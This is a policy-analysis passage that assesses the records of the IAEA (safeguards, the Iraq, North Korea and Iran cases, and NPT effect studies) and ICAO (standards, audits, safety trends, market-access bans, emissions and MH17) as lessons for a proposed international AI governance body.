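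At first the agency inspected only the particular materials and plants that a state agreed to put under safeguards, often because a seller insisted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, expanded its inspections. Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* describes a bargain in which five recognised nuclear-weapon states would work towards disarmament and share peaceful technology, and the other members would never seek weapons. Argentine critics called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Applying these safeguards became the agency's most important job, under a treaty that did not exist when the agency opened.

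Someone estimating the agency's effects from its statute in 1957 would probably have spent a lot of effort on the fuel bank. They could have seen that inspections were possible, but the scale of inspections depended on politics more than a decade away. Estimating an AI agency's effects from its draft charter risks a similar mistake.

### Two tasks and a small budget

The agency still has both of its original tasks, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to apply safeguards. It promotes nuclear energy partly through a technical cooperation programme, which gives members equipment, training and advice. Much of this assistance has little to do with power stations and supports other uses, such as treating cancer with radiotherapy and sterilising insect pests with radiation. The assistance gives countries without reactors a reason to join, and the agency had 178 members by 2024, according to *Governing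 dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

In the mid-2020s the agency's regular budget was a little over €400 million a year, and a bit less than 40% of it went to safeguards. That came to roughly €160 million a year for checking that civilian nuclear material stayed in civilian use, and the United States paid about a quarter of it.

The two tasks can interfere with each other. The political scientist Patrick Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals inside the agency sometimes slow its adoption of better detection tools, and that it is unclear whether technical help, safeguards or nuclear safety should take priority.

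### From a declaration to the Security Council

For a country without nuclear weapons, safeguards work like this:

1. The state signs an agreement with the agency and declares all its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out, and the state reports the figures to the agency in Vienna.
3. Inspectors visit. They compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they put seals and cameras on stored material so that they needn't measure it all again next time. An unbroken chain of these checks gives the agency what it calls "continuity of knowledge".
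4. Analysts combine the results with other information, such as satellite images, and ask the state to explain anything that doesn't fit.
5. If the explanations fall short, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit. Thirteen have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 for two years.
6. The Board decides whether the state has broken its obligations, and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

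As Wasil and colleagues point out, the agency can only give information to the UN Security Council and to member states. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

The basic calculation in step 3 is the amount of material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Measurement errors can make nuclear material appear to be missing when it is not, so the agency needs to know how large a loss matters. It uses thresholds of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Highly enriched uranium contains more than 20% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium.

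A loss of eight kilograms of plutonium would be obvious at a small research reactor. But if a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, ten times the eight-kilogram threshold. Accounting alone could not rule out a theft large enough for several bombs. The agency relies much more on cameras, seals and frequent visits at such plants.

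Detecting a loss is useful only if it happens in time and someone acts on it. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* treats the capability to detect a significant violation, the timeliness of detection and the response as separate questions. In the agency's best-known cases, different parts of this process failed.

### Iraq and the undeclared programme

Iraq was an NPT member, and during the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material without finding any missing. Meanwhile Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. They discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider rights of access, and defectors and foreign intelligence services told them where to look.

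The inspectors accurately verified what Iraq declared, but in practice nobody was checking whether its declarations were complete. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the agency's staff responded at the end of 1993 by starting Programme 93+2, a plan for stronger safeguards, and presented their measures to the Board in 1995. The most significant measure that needed no new legal authority was to evaluate everything known about a state together, whereas analysts had previously assessed its facilities one by one.

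Other measures needed new authority, and they became the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in 1997. States that accept it report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared enriched uranium. Accepting the protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 states have brought it into force. The protocol was a real improvement, but its text came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and states took many more years to adopt it.

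A later episode in Iraq reflects better on the agency. In March 2003 its inspectors, back in the country after four years away, reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American search teams later came to the same conclusion. Inspectors with strong rights of access can apparently establish that a programme does not exist, which is harder than finding one that does. But the governments that most needed the inspectors' finding had other sources of information and other motives.

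### North Korea and the refusal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its safeguards agreement take effect until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's laboratories analysed samples from the site, and the mix of isotopes pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency's Board referred the case to the Security Council within weeks.

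Detection worked very well in North Korea. In less than a year, the agency used its own measurements to find a discrepancy of a kind that had gone undetected in Iraq for a decade. North Korea is the only case in that review in which Roberts credits the agency with detecting the violation.

The response was weaker. The Council asked North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions, partly because China opposed them. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium production and inspectors monitored the frozen plants. The deal collapsed after eight years, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned briefly but have had no access since 2009, according to Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). The agency can still see from outside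 that the country is expanding its enrichment plant at Yongbyon, but this information, though useful, does not amount to a safeguard.

The agency's work probably had some effect. There might have been no deal without the 1992 measurements, and the United States would have had less reason to trust the freeze without inspectors on site. An eight-year delay has some value even if it ends badly. But during those years North Korea also secretly worked on enriching uranium at places the inspectors weren't watching.

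### Iran up to November 2026

Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 through an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. Wasil and colleagues recount that inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, the agency reported this to the Security Council, and sanctions and years of negotiation led to a deal in 2015. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agency confirmed that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits.

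The agency missed the start of the programme but afterwards did well at almost everything it was asked to do. A decision in Washington ended the deal, although no inspection result had justified that decision.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the visit never took place (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attack. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

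Access improved a little, then worsened again. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombing had spared. That month the Board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). In February 2026 fighting broke out again, and the agency stopped all its field work in Iran. By June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA (2026) acknowledged that it could not fulfil its obligations anywhere else in the country. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors again went only to Bushehr in the quarter before the November 2026 Board meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

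The missing uranium is close to weapons grade. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 times the 25-kilogram threshold. This fits Director General Rafael Grossi's warning that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but nobody has checked it since June 2025.

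Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that information from inspections must stay confidential. Any inspectorate might cause harm if the information it collects to reassure one government helps another choose targets. There is no good public evidence that this happened in Iran, and Israel and the United States have their own spies and satellites. But a state has less reason to let inspectors in if it believes their information is used this way. By mid-November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

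Inspectors could give the precise figure of 440.9 kilograms only because they had access until the bombing started. Within days, they knew almost nothing about where the stockpile was. Monitoring of this kind has to be continuous, and it depends on the state's consent and on the site not being bombed.

### What the treaty changed

Iraq, North Korea and Iran are a biased sample of the countries the agency inspects. Researchers rarely write case studies of countries where inspectors found everything in order, so the cases can show how safeguards fail but not how often. Statistical studies cover many more countries, but most of them measure the effect of belonging to the NPT, which covers more than the agency's work.

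*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, gives two main reasons to expect the treaty to limit the spread. The treaty gives states better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and it can strengthen opponents of the bomb in a country's domestic politics.

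Studies of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation have had mixed results. Of 13 that CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Weapons programmes are secret and rare, so reclassifying a few of them can change a study's result. The selection effect is a bigger problem, because countries join for different reasons. Some members never wanted the bomb, some wanted it but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, and in some a later government regretted joining. The data don't distinguish these groups, and a country that wants a bomb has every reason to pose as one that doesn't. CSIS calls this kind of problem a "fundamentally unidentified question", an econometric term meaning that the available data might never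 isolate the cause.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) is the best-known attempt to get around this problem. Each observation in the study is one country in one year. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year. They then matched observations of members with observations of non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and ran a regression on the matched sample. According to CSIS, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

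Among 100 similar countries, that is the difference between six or seven pursuing a bomb at any given time and about one. Compounding the yearly figures would not give a valid lifetime probability, because a weapons programme lasts for years and the same country is counted again each year.

Matching corrects only for differences between members and non-members that the researchers can measure. Unmeasured differences could explain the entire result if, for reasons the model missed, five or six more countries per hundred had wanted the bomb all along among non-members than among members. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but a smaller one could still account for some of the gap. Since nearly every country is now a member, the non-members in the comparison are mostly from earlier decades, plus a few determined holdouts such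 as India, Israel and Pakistan.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a different explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They use a formal model and historical evidence rather than a matched sample, so there is no comparable effect size. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep nuclear weapons scarce, and used rewards and threats to get weaker states into the treaty. Selection is part of this theory, because countries join when powerful states want them to. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the pressure that made a country sign would also have discouraged it from building a bomb, so comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's own effect. Inspectors would still matter because they help the great powers know whom to press, but only while those powers agreed.

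### Whether nuclear assistance spreads weapons

The agency also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, which may have worked against its safeguards. A country that learns to run reactors and handle nuclear fuel is closer to being able to build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that was not under agency safeguards. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and the United States had supplied the heavy water.

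Fuhrmann tested the idea more widely in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation from the second half of the 20th century. Countries that received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. These agreements were between governments, so the result is about civil nuclear assistance in general, not the agency's assistance in particular.

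Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, were meaningfully more likely to pursue weapons. This is direct evidence that the agency did some harm.

Both studies control for other influences on proliferation, such as military threats, but neither could assign assistance at random. A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb will ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the intention could lead to the assistance rather than the reverse. Politics also affects who gets help. Countries at odds with the United States tend to receive more when they sit on the Board, or after they make concessions on proliferation. Rewarding concessions could hide some of the harm, because assistance would go to states that had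 just become less likely to build weapons.

Other researchers doubt that the harm is large, or even that it exists. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia under Tito, argues that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to make weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civilian energy programme increases technical capacity but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

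The type of help seems to matter most. Teaching a country to process nuclear fuel gives decent reason to worry, while providing radiotherapy machines gives very little. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate already includes some of the harm from assistance, because members receive it as part of the bargain and still pursue nuclear weapons at a much lower rate. For an AI body with a double mandate, such as Belfield's, these studies are a reason to be careful about which kinds of benefit to share.

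### Kennedy's warning and the rival explanations

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today, half a century after 1975, there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built bombs and gave them up, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

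The agency does not deserve credit for the whole gap between Kennedy's forecast and what happened, because it was already six years old when he made the forecast, though the NPT did not yet exist. He also made the forecast conditional ("unless we are successful"), and he wanted a nuclear test ban, which gave him reasons to choose alarming numbers. It is easier to count the countries that could build a bomb than those that will want one. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* calls any assessment of the treaty partly a debate about "dogs that didn't bark", and warns against inferring causation from correlation.

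Several other things could have kept the dogs quiet:

- **Alliances.** West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work in the 1970s by threatening to withdraw support.
- **Cost.** A bomb programme takes years and a lot of scarce expertise. Most countries have no enemy that would make it worthwhile.
- **Sanctions and force.** Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and a secret negotiation. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.
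- **Norms.** Sweden seriously considered a bomb in the 1950s and decided against it, and by now a democracy that wanted one would have a lot of explaining to do at home and abroad.

Inspectors matter much more to some of these explanations than to others. Sweden would probably have made the same decision without them. But sanctions are easier to organise when an independent body has found a violation, as the IAEA did in Iran, and a promise not to build weapons is more believable if someone checks that it is kept.

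Multiplying through some assumptions can show how much is uncertain. The figures below are illustrative, since no study has measured the shares.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra nuclear powers today without any of these restraints | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Share that the treaty and its inspections prevented | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Part of that share that would vanish without inspections | 20% | 40% | 70% |
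| Nuclear powers prevented by inspections | 0.06 | 0.7 | 6.2 |

The 11 and the 6 come from Kennedy's warning, and the 3 assumes he exaggerated. The 80% is roughly the reduction Fuhrmann and Lupu found, since 1.14 is 83% less than 6.65. The estimates range from a 6% chance of having prevented one nuclear power to having prevented about six. At the low end, the net effect would be slightly harmful (0.06 − 0.10) if assistance through the technical cooperation programme added even a tenth of a nuclear power on average. In the middle column, it would still be clearly good, and cheap at €160 million a year.

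The shares of credit also needn't add up to 100%. Suppose sanctions work only when inspectors supply evidence, and evidence works only when sanctions might follow. If the two together stopped three countries from building nuclear weapons, all three would have built them if either had been missing, so each is fully responsible in the counterfactual sense. There is then no single correct share to assign to the agency.

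The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons without a formal inspection process, so it offers a rough comparison with the IAEA. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union signed it and secretly developed the weapons anyway, until defectors exposed the programme. This is some evidence that treaties work better with inspections, but it's not very strong, because laboratories are easier to hide than enrichment plants and the Soviet Union was much harder to punish than most of the countries the IAEA inspects.

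### Whether the agency has already failed

Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" say that the IAEA itself has already failed. They can cite Iraq's secret programme, North Korea's bombs and a large amount of Iranian uranium that is unaccounted for. Roberts argues more carefully that, even with better tools, the safeguards system can't be relied on to react fast enough when a state diverts material to weapons, and that governments do not agree on how to deal with violators.

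Belfield takes nearly the opposite view, calling the nuclear regime an international achievement that took decades to build, in which "misuse is prevented" and the benefits are broadly shared. That description of the record is too generous, because Iraq misused its membership for a decade and North Korea used its membership to get within reach of a bomb before leaving.

Defenders have a stronger argument in CSIS's observation that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has ever left the treaty. But the first claim is partly true by definition, because it doesn't count a country that expels the inspectors before it finishes its bomb. It also excludes countries that never joined.

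Compared with a plausible world without inspectors, the IAEA probably did some good, mostly by making violations harder to hide and promises easier to believe. Calling it a failure means comparing it with a world with no new nuclear states, which nobody promised and the agency had no power to bring about. The evidence that it did some good is moderate, while the evidence that it can't enforce anything by itself is about as strong as evidence in this field gets. Under Belfield's proposal, a country that broke the agency's rules could lose its supply of advanced chips, a penalty the IAEA lacks. That would help only if the states that make the chips were willing to stop selling them, and the Security Council's handling of North Korea is a reason to doubt that they always would be.

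## The record of the International Civil Aviation Organization

Governments have been more willing to impose such a penalty in aviation. The United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries that supervise them badly, judging those countries largely by ICAO standards. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft itself, just as the IAEA cannot stop a weapons programme. People who think international bodies work often cite ICAO because flying has become far safer during its lifetime, but many other things also made flying safer.

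### What governments agreed in Chicago

In November 1944, 52 states sent delegates to Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. They agreed that each state controls the airspace above its territory, that international flying needs common technical rules, and that a permanent organisation should write them. The Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, took effect in 1947.

The delegates could not agree on who would fly where, or at what price. The United States had most of the world's transport aircraft and wanted open competition. Britain wanted an international authority to share out routes and limit the number of flights. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own and run the airlines on the main routes. All these plans failed, and countries have since exchanged landing rights mostly through two-country agreements, starting with one between the United States and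 Britain in Bermuda in 1946.

The same delegates settled safety within a few weeks but did not settle economic questions. One likely reason is that every country gains when foreign aircraft overhead are airworthy, whereas a route given to one country's airline is lost to another's. A rival explanation is novelty, since a commission under a 1919 Paris convention had already written technical rules for its mostly European members, but nobody had ever run an airline for the whole world. The conference alone can't show which explanation is right.

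A forecast based on the founding text would have been more accurate for ICAO than for the IAEA, because writing technical standards is still one of ICAO's main jobs. But it would have missed ICAO's audits, which began 55 years after the text was written.

### How a proposal becomes a standard

ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, on everything from pilot licences to runway markings. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes most of the route that a new one takes:

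1. Accident investigators, a state, a regional body or the industry propose a change.
2. A group of specialists from governments and industry drafts it.
3. The Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 expert members, reviews the draft, sends it to states and industry for comment, and revises it.
4. The Council, on which 36 states sit, adopts the standard. This takes a two-thirds vote.
5. The standard becomes effective about four months after the Council session, as *ICAO Amendment Process* explains, unless a majority of ICAO's members object.
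6. States have to apply it from a later date.

The process typically takes about two years, and some states then implement the standards late. A working paper for ICAO's Assembly proposed that the Council investigate why states around the world struggle to meet the dates for certain standards.

A state that can't or won't follow a standard may keep its own rule, but Article 38 of the convention obliges it to notify ICAO of the difference immediately. This duty doesn't cover recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. The opt-out makes agreement easier, because a government that dislikes a draft has less reason to fight it. It also makes the number of standards a poor measure of what airlines do. A state might file no differences because it complies with everything, or because nobody in its aviation authority has checked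 whether it does.

### What the auditors measure

Accidents rose in the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began auditing its members. Its auditors examine a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* describes a list of 790 questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. The score is:

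score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 490 satisfactory answers to 700 applicable questions scores 70%. Every question counts equally in this overall score, so a state can gain as much by fixing a minor procedure as by fixing a dangerous gap. ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

The average audit score for 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but most of the improvement was in setting up safety oversight rather than carrying it out. Auditors assess eight elements. Scores for the five that cover whether a state has laws, regulations, an authority, qualified staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for the three that cover whether it uses them to license and inspect operators and resolve safety problems rose by only 3.7 points. The score for resolving known problems rose from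 55.1% to 57.1% over the ten years.

ICAO also cites repeat audits, in which scores rose by an average of 4.9 points, as evidence that the programme improves supervision. But scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. With such large changes in both directions, the small average gain could come from changes in the questions or from unusually low scores returning to normal, rather than from better supervision. Six states, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, had never had an audit by the end of 2024.

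### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die on it. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their figures:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
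| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Passengers in the last period were about 39 times safer than those in the first.

ICAO data published in July 2026 show 85 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2025, down from 95 in 2024, although there were more flights. Four were fatal, compared with ten the year before, and the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because the crash of an Air India flight in Ahmedabad killed 260 people.

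A single crash can greatly change a year's death toll, so one year's toll is weak evidence of an agency's performance. There were 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, compared with 12.2 in 2017, which ICAO (2018) called the safest year on record. Accident counts also depend on definitions. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts eight fatal accidents in 2025, twice as many as ICAO.

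### Dividing the credit

To show the effect of its audits, ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number there would have been if the accident rate had never fallen below its 1975–1999 low. That counterfactual is too pessimistic because flying was already getting safer before the audits began.

Barnett's figures allow a fairer comparison. Between 1968–1977 and 1988–1997, the risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of 3.7. If it had fallen by the same factor over the next 20 years, there would have been one death per 4.8 million boardings in 2008–2017. There was one per 7.9 million, so the risk was 39% lower than the earlier trend implied. It was 84% lower than it would have been with no improvement after 1988–1997.

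Even the 39% includes the effects of everything that changed, not just the audits. The audits' effect could also be larger than 39%, because progress might have slowed without them. Barnett says it is "really hard" to keep improving at the same rate after decades of large gains.

Other explanations for the improvement in aviation safety are strong. Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), in *Analyzing aviation safety*, list more reliable engines, flight simulators, better weather forecasts and careful accident investigation. They write that terrain-warning devices have almost eliminated crashes in which a working aircraft carrying one flies into the ground. Barnett mentions collision avoidance systems, training, and the work of the American aviation regulator and accident investigators.

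Insurers and leasing companies also have money at stake when an aircraft crashes, and can refuse to do business with a careless airline. But Oster and colleagues cite Ian Savage's argument that passengers won't pay extra for safety because they can't easily tell which airlines are safer. An airline that spends more on safety than its rivals may therefore get little in return, so regulators still have a role.

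Much of ICAO's contribution was to spread safety measures that others had developed. The United States required ground-warning devices on large airliners in the 1970s, and ICAO later made them an international standard. ICAO's rules on accident investigation probably matter even more. They allow investigators from the countries that designed and built an aircraft to take part wherever it crashes, and they require investigations to aim at preventing accidents rather than assigning blame. As a result, a fault that appears in one country can be fixed on aircraft everywhere.

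Aviation would still have had international rules without ICAO. Before the Second World War, the Paris convention covered mainly Europe, and a separate convention, signed in Havana in 1928, covered the Americas. The world could plausibly have had a few regional rulebooks instead, with American and European regulators setting the rules for most large aircraft because the main manufacturers are there. Countries outside those regions would probably have adopted safety measures later. ICAO therefore deserves some credit for how widely and quickly safety improvements spread, but much less for the improvements themselves.

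### Whether better scores mean fewer deaths

In a master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, Spence (2013) compared member states and found that those that complied more with ICAO's standards had lower fatality rates. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its aviation industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, using a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are usually low but occasionally very high. Fatality rates were also associated with national income and population. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) likewise reports that audit scores correlate with accident rates, and that states with more air traffic tend to score higher.

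These results point in the same direction, but correlation does not show how many deaths a better score prevents. A rich country can afford inspectors, and its airlines can also afford newer aircraft and better training. Controlling for national income removes only part of this problem. Causation can also run the other way, since a crash may shame a government into reforms that raise its score. Crashes are also so rare that a small state with poor supervision may have none for 20 years.

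Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* gives a way to estimate the size roughly. It reports that deficient government oversight contributed to 33% of commercial accidents over a five-year period. If removing a contributing factor always prevents the accident, perfect oversight would have prevented about a third of them. Between 2014 and 2024, the average audit score rose by 6.2 points, which closed about 17% of the gap between 62.5% and a perfect score. If accidents fall in proportion to that gap, the improvement prevented roughly:

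0.33 × 0.17 ≈ 0.06

That is about 6% of accidents, and the audits account for all of it only if they caused the whole rise in scores. This figure leaves out ICAO's standards and its first 15 years of audits, so it doesn't capture the agency's total effect. But it suggests that the recent audits explain only a small part of a decline that has halved the risk of flying roughly every decade.

The gap in safety between countries also suggests that standards alone are not enough. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers by safety record. In 2018–2022 the death risk per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the bottom tier as in the top one, although nearly all these countries belong to ICAO. Sorting by safety record guarantees some gap, but differences in wealth and national supervision probably explain much of one this large.

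### Why access to rich markets matters

The American programme for assessing foreign aviation supervision began in 1992. According to AeroSafety World (2009), it rates countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. Category 1 means that the country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones.

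The EU has a harsher tool, a list of banned airlines that can include one airline or every airline from a country. After crashes involving West Caribbean Airways, TANS of Peru and Mandala of Indonesia in 2005, investigators found inadequate oversight in each case, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *A Place on the List*. The EU then created its list and published the first version in March 2006. By November 2009 the list covered all airlines from 15 countries, as Werfelman reported in *Checking the List* (2010).

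These restrictions give governments a reason to fix problems that ICAO can only report. In 2015 ICAO publicly warned of a significant safety concern in Thailand, and the United States downgraded the country to Category 2. Thai Airways earned a third of its revenue on European routes, according to Thailand Business News (2015), so an EU ban would have done much more damage. The government worked to avoid one, and the EU left Thai Airways off its list. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the top rating until 2025.

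The number of lives the restrictions save is less clear. A European Commission report called the list "a success story from every angle", according to Werfelman, and the Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) described it as a strong incentive for other countries to improve. But the Commission runs the list, so it was judging its own work. Banned airlines may also have been improving already, and if airlines are banned after unusually bad years, their safety records will tend to improve afterwards even if the ban has no effect.

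The restrictions also do harm, and a safe airline can suffer because its government employs too few inspectors. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* estimates what the country's 2019 downgrade could cost its wider economy. It compares changes over time between affected and unaffected groups, then uses data on trade between industries to trace the losses beyond aviation.

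Exclusion also works badly against airlines that fly only within a poor country, because they have no European routes to lose, and against the largest aviation powers, which are hard to punish even when their own regulators fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after the American regulator had approved a flawed flight-control system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns against relying too heavily on manufacturers to certify themselves, as the regulator did. After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, which helped contain the damage.

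The United States and the European Union could restrict airlines without ICAO, but they would need their own standards, and the affected countries could more easily dismiss the bans as protectionism. ICAO's rules and the threat of exclusion make each other more effective, as nuclear inspections and sanctions do. Trager and colleagues want to copy this combination for AI.

### The weaker record on emissions

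Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries were to work through ICAO to limit emissions from international flights. Countries took 19 years to agree on the main scheme, CORSIA (the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation). Airlines caused about 2% of global greenhouse gas emissions at the time, and without stronger measures their emissions would have tripled by 2050, according to Uniting Aviation.

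CORSIA does not cap emissions. Airlines buy credits for reductions elsewhere, such as forest protection, to offset part of what they emit. For most of the scheme's life, the amount is:

offsets = airline's covered emissions × (sector's emissions − baseline) ÷ sector's emissions

Since 2024 the baseline has been 85% of the sector's 2019 emissions. If the baseline is 510 million tonnes and the sector emits 600 million, each airline must offset 15% of its emissions, so an airline that emits 10 million tonnes must offset 1.5 million. It pays nothing under the scheme for the other 8.5 million. The real reduction may be less than 1.5 million tonnes, because a forest credit doesn't reduce emissions if nobody was going to cut down the trees.

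Participation in CORSIA, ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme, is voluntary until the end of 2026. Airlines had nothing to offset for 2021–2023 because the pandemic had kept emissions below the baseline. CORSIA has given countries a common system for measuring and reporting emissions, but its early years are poor evidence of a climate benefit.

The EU also tried to use access to its market to regulate emissions. It planned to make airlines pay, from 2012, for emissions from entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. The United States, China and India objected, and China held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights and waited for ICAO to act. Market access had been enough to win changes in aviation safety, where few governments openly defend dangerous airlines, but it was not enough on emissions because large countries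 thought the rule itself was unfair.

### Attacks on civil aircraft

ICAO has even less power when a government is responsible for an attack. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO's members amended the convention to prohibit states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight (Article 3 *bis*).

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council in March 2022. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014* (2025). On 12 May 2025 the Council decided that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the Council's first ruling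 on the merits of a dispute between members, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* (2025).

The decision came almost 11 years after the attack, and Russia appealed it to the International Court of Justice. The decision gave the victims' families an official finding and may help the two governments negotiate reparations, but there is little reason to think it will deter a country at war. Russia lost its Council seat in 2022 and failed to win it back in September 2025, as Goncharova reported in *Russia fails to regain seat on UN aviation body* (2025). Russia can tolerate the embarrassment of losing a seat, since it has accepted far heavier sanctions.

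In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight and arrest a dissident journalist on board. The EU closed its airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks afterwards, but ICAO's Council took more than a year to condemn the diversion.

### Which conditions explain the successes

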